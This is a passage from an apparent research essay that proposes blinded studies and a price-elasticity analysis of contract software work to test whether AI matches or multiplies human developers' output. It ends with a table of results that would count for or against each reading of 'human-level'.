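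The person who made the request would try all three results without knowing who had produced which, say which were acceptable and choose the best. They would also guess which came from the AI, to show whether the blinding had worked. Three months later, an independent developer would add the same small feature to each accepted version, and researchers would record how long each addition took, to identify code that works but is hard to maintain.

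Half of the employees and half of the contractors would work without AI, for extra pay if necessary. If the AI system matched the developers working without AI, it would be as productive as a developer without AI. To show that a firm no longer needs developers, the system would also have to match those who used AI. Acceptance rates would be accurate to within about five percentage points for the AI system and seven for each of the four groups of developers.

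Tests on freelance jobs, such as those by the Center for AI Safety, come closest to this design, but they start from finished briefs and the clients don't judge the results. Hong's tests used real work, but from only one organisation.

The main weakness is that requesters learn during the study. If the contractors ask how refunds should work, the requester may realise that it matters, and then judge the other results by a standard that nobody gave the other developers. Starting all three versions on the same day and taking questions in writing would reduce this problem but not remove it.

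### Prices and output in contract work

Experiments like these can't show how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Without knowing that, employment figures can't settle the question either. Suppose AI multiplies each developer's output by $g$, the price of software falls in proportion, and a 1% fall in price raises demand by about $\varepsilon$%. The number of developers is then multiplied by

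$$g^{\,\varepsilon-1}$$

A 10% fall in employment could mean that AI raised output per developer by only 11% while customers bought the same amount of software as before ($\varepsilon = 0$), or that AI doubled output per developer while customers bought 80% more ($\varepsilon \approx 0.85$). Chen and Stratton could not rule out a 10% fall in engineering jobs, but even an exact figure would not have been enough to distinguish these cases. If $\varepsilon$ were 1.5, doubling output per developer would *raise* employment by 41%.

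Prices would distinguish the two cases, because the price falls by 10% in the first and by half in the second. Contract work is well suited to this test because each job has a price and the client either accepts the result or doesn't. Researchers could collect records of all software jobs since 2021 from several freelancing sites and a group of software agencies, along with data on wages and vacancies for similar roles.

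The studies would then compare kinds of work at which agents have improved a lot with kinds at which they have improved little over the same months. They would measure the price of an accepted job, hourly pay, vacancies, the number of jobs completed and how often clients asked for changes. If agents were doing the work well, prices should fall towards the cost of running and checking them, and clients should buy more work. If prices and completed jobs fell together, the more likely cause would be weaker demand, or clients using agents themselves instead of hiring.

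The study's main weakness is that some clients do the work themselves. If they give the easy jobs to agents, only the hard jobs reach the freelancing sites, and the average price may rise even as AI takes over much of the work. To reduce this problem, researchers could ask for quotes on the same 50 job descriptions every three months.

### Results that would count for or against human-level output

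The evidence needed depends on what "human-level" means.

| Reading | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI working alone matches a developer on the same task | On well-specified requests with equal budgets, requesters accept the AI's work about as often as the developers', and it is about as easy to extend | Requesters accept the AI's work clearly less often, or adding to it takes much longer |
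| A developer with AI outproduces one without | People who give up AI for a month finish less, and teams with better agents release more accepted work per human hour, even after repairs | Better agents lead to more code but no more accepted releases, or repairs use up the gain |
| AI can do the whole job | Requesters accept the AI's work as often as that of employees who use AI, on vague requests too, and quotes for contract work fall close to the cost of running agents | People do clearly better on vague requests, and those requests take up much of the working week |

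Researchers should decide in advance what "about as often" means, for example no more than ten percentage points lower. They should also avoid treating an unclear result as a negative one. If the team trial gave an interval from a 5% loss to a 50% gain, better agents alone might raise a team's output a lot or not at all. An interval from a 5% loss to an 8% gain would be good evidence that they don't raise it much.

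The first two readings also need a specific effect size. A 20% gain would show that AI helps developers, but not support a forecast that firms will ship twice as much software. Researchers should separately report comparisons with contractors and with employees, since an AI system could match one group and fall well short of the other.

Mixed results are quite likely, and the studies together could help explain them. For example, AI might match employees on well-specified requests, and such requests might take up 60% of developers' time, yet teams with better agents might still release hardly any more software. If teams with extra reviewers release much more, review is the bottleneck, and AI that reviews well could raise output a great deal. If extra reviewers make no difference either, the delay probably has another cause, such as waiting for clinics to try the new invoices.

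Rising employment would be some evidence against the claim that AI can do the whole job, since firms have little reason to hire people for work that AI does equally well for less money. It would not be evidence against the claim that AI makes developers more productive, because demand for software may have grown faster than productivity. Firms can also take years to change how they hire, so the blind comparison would probably produce an answer first.
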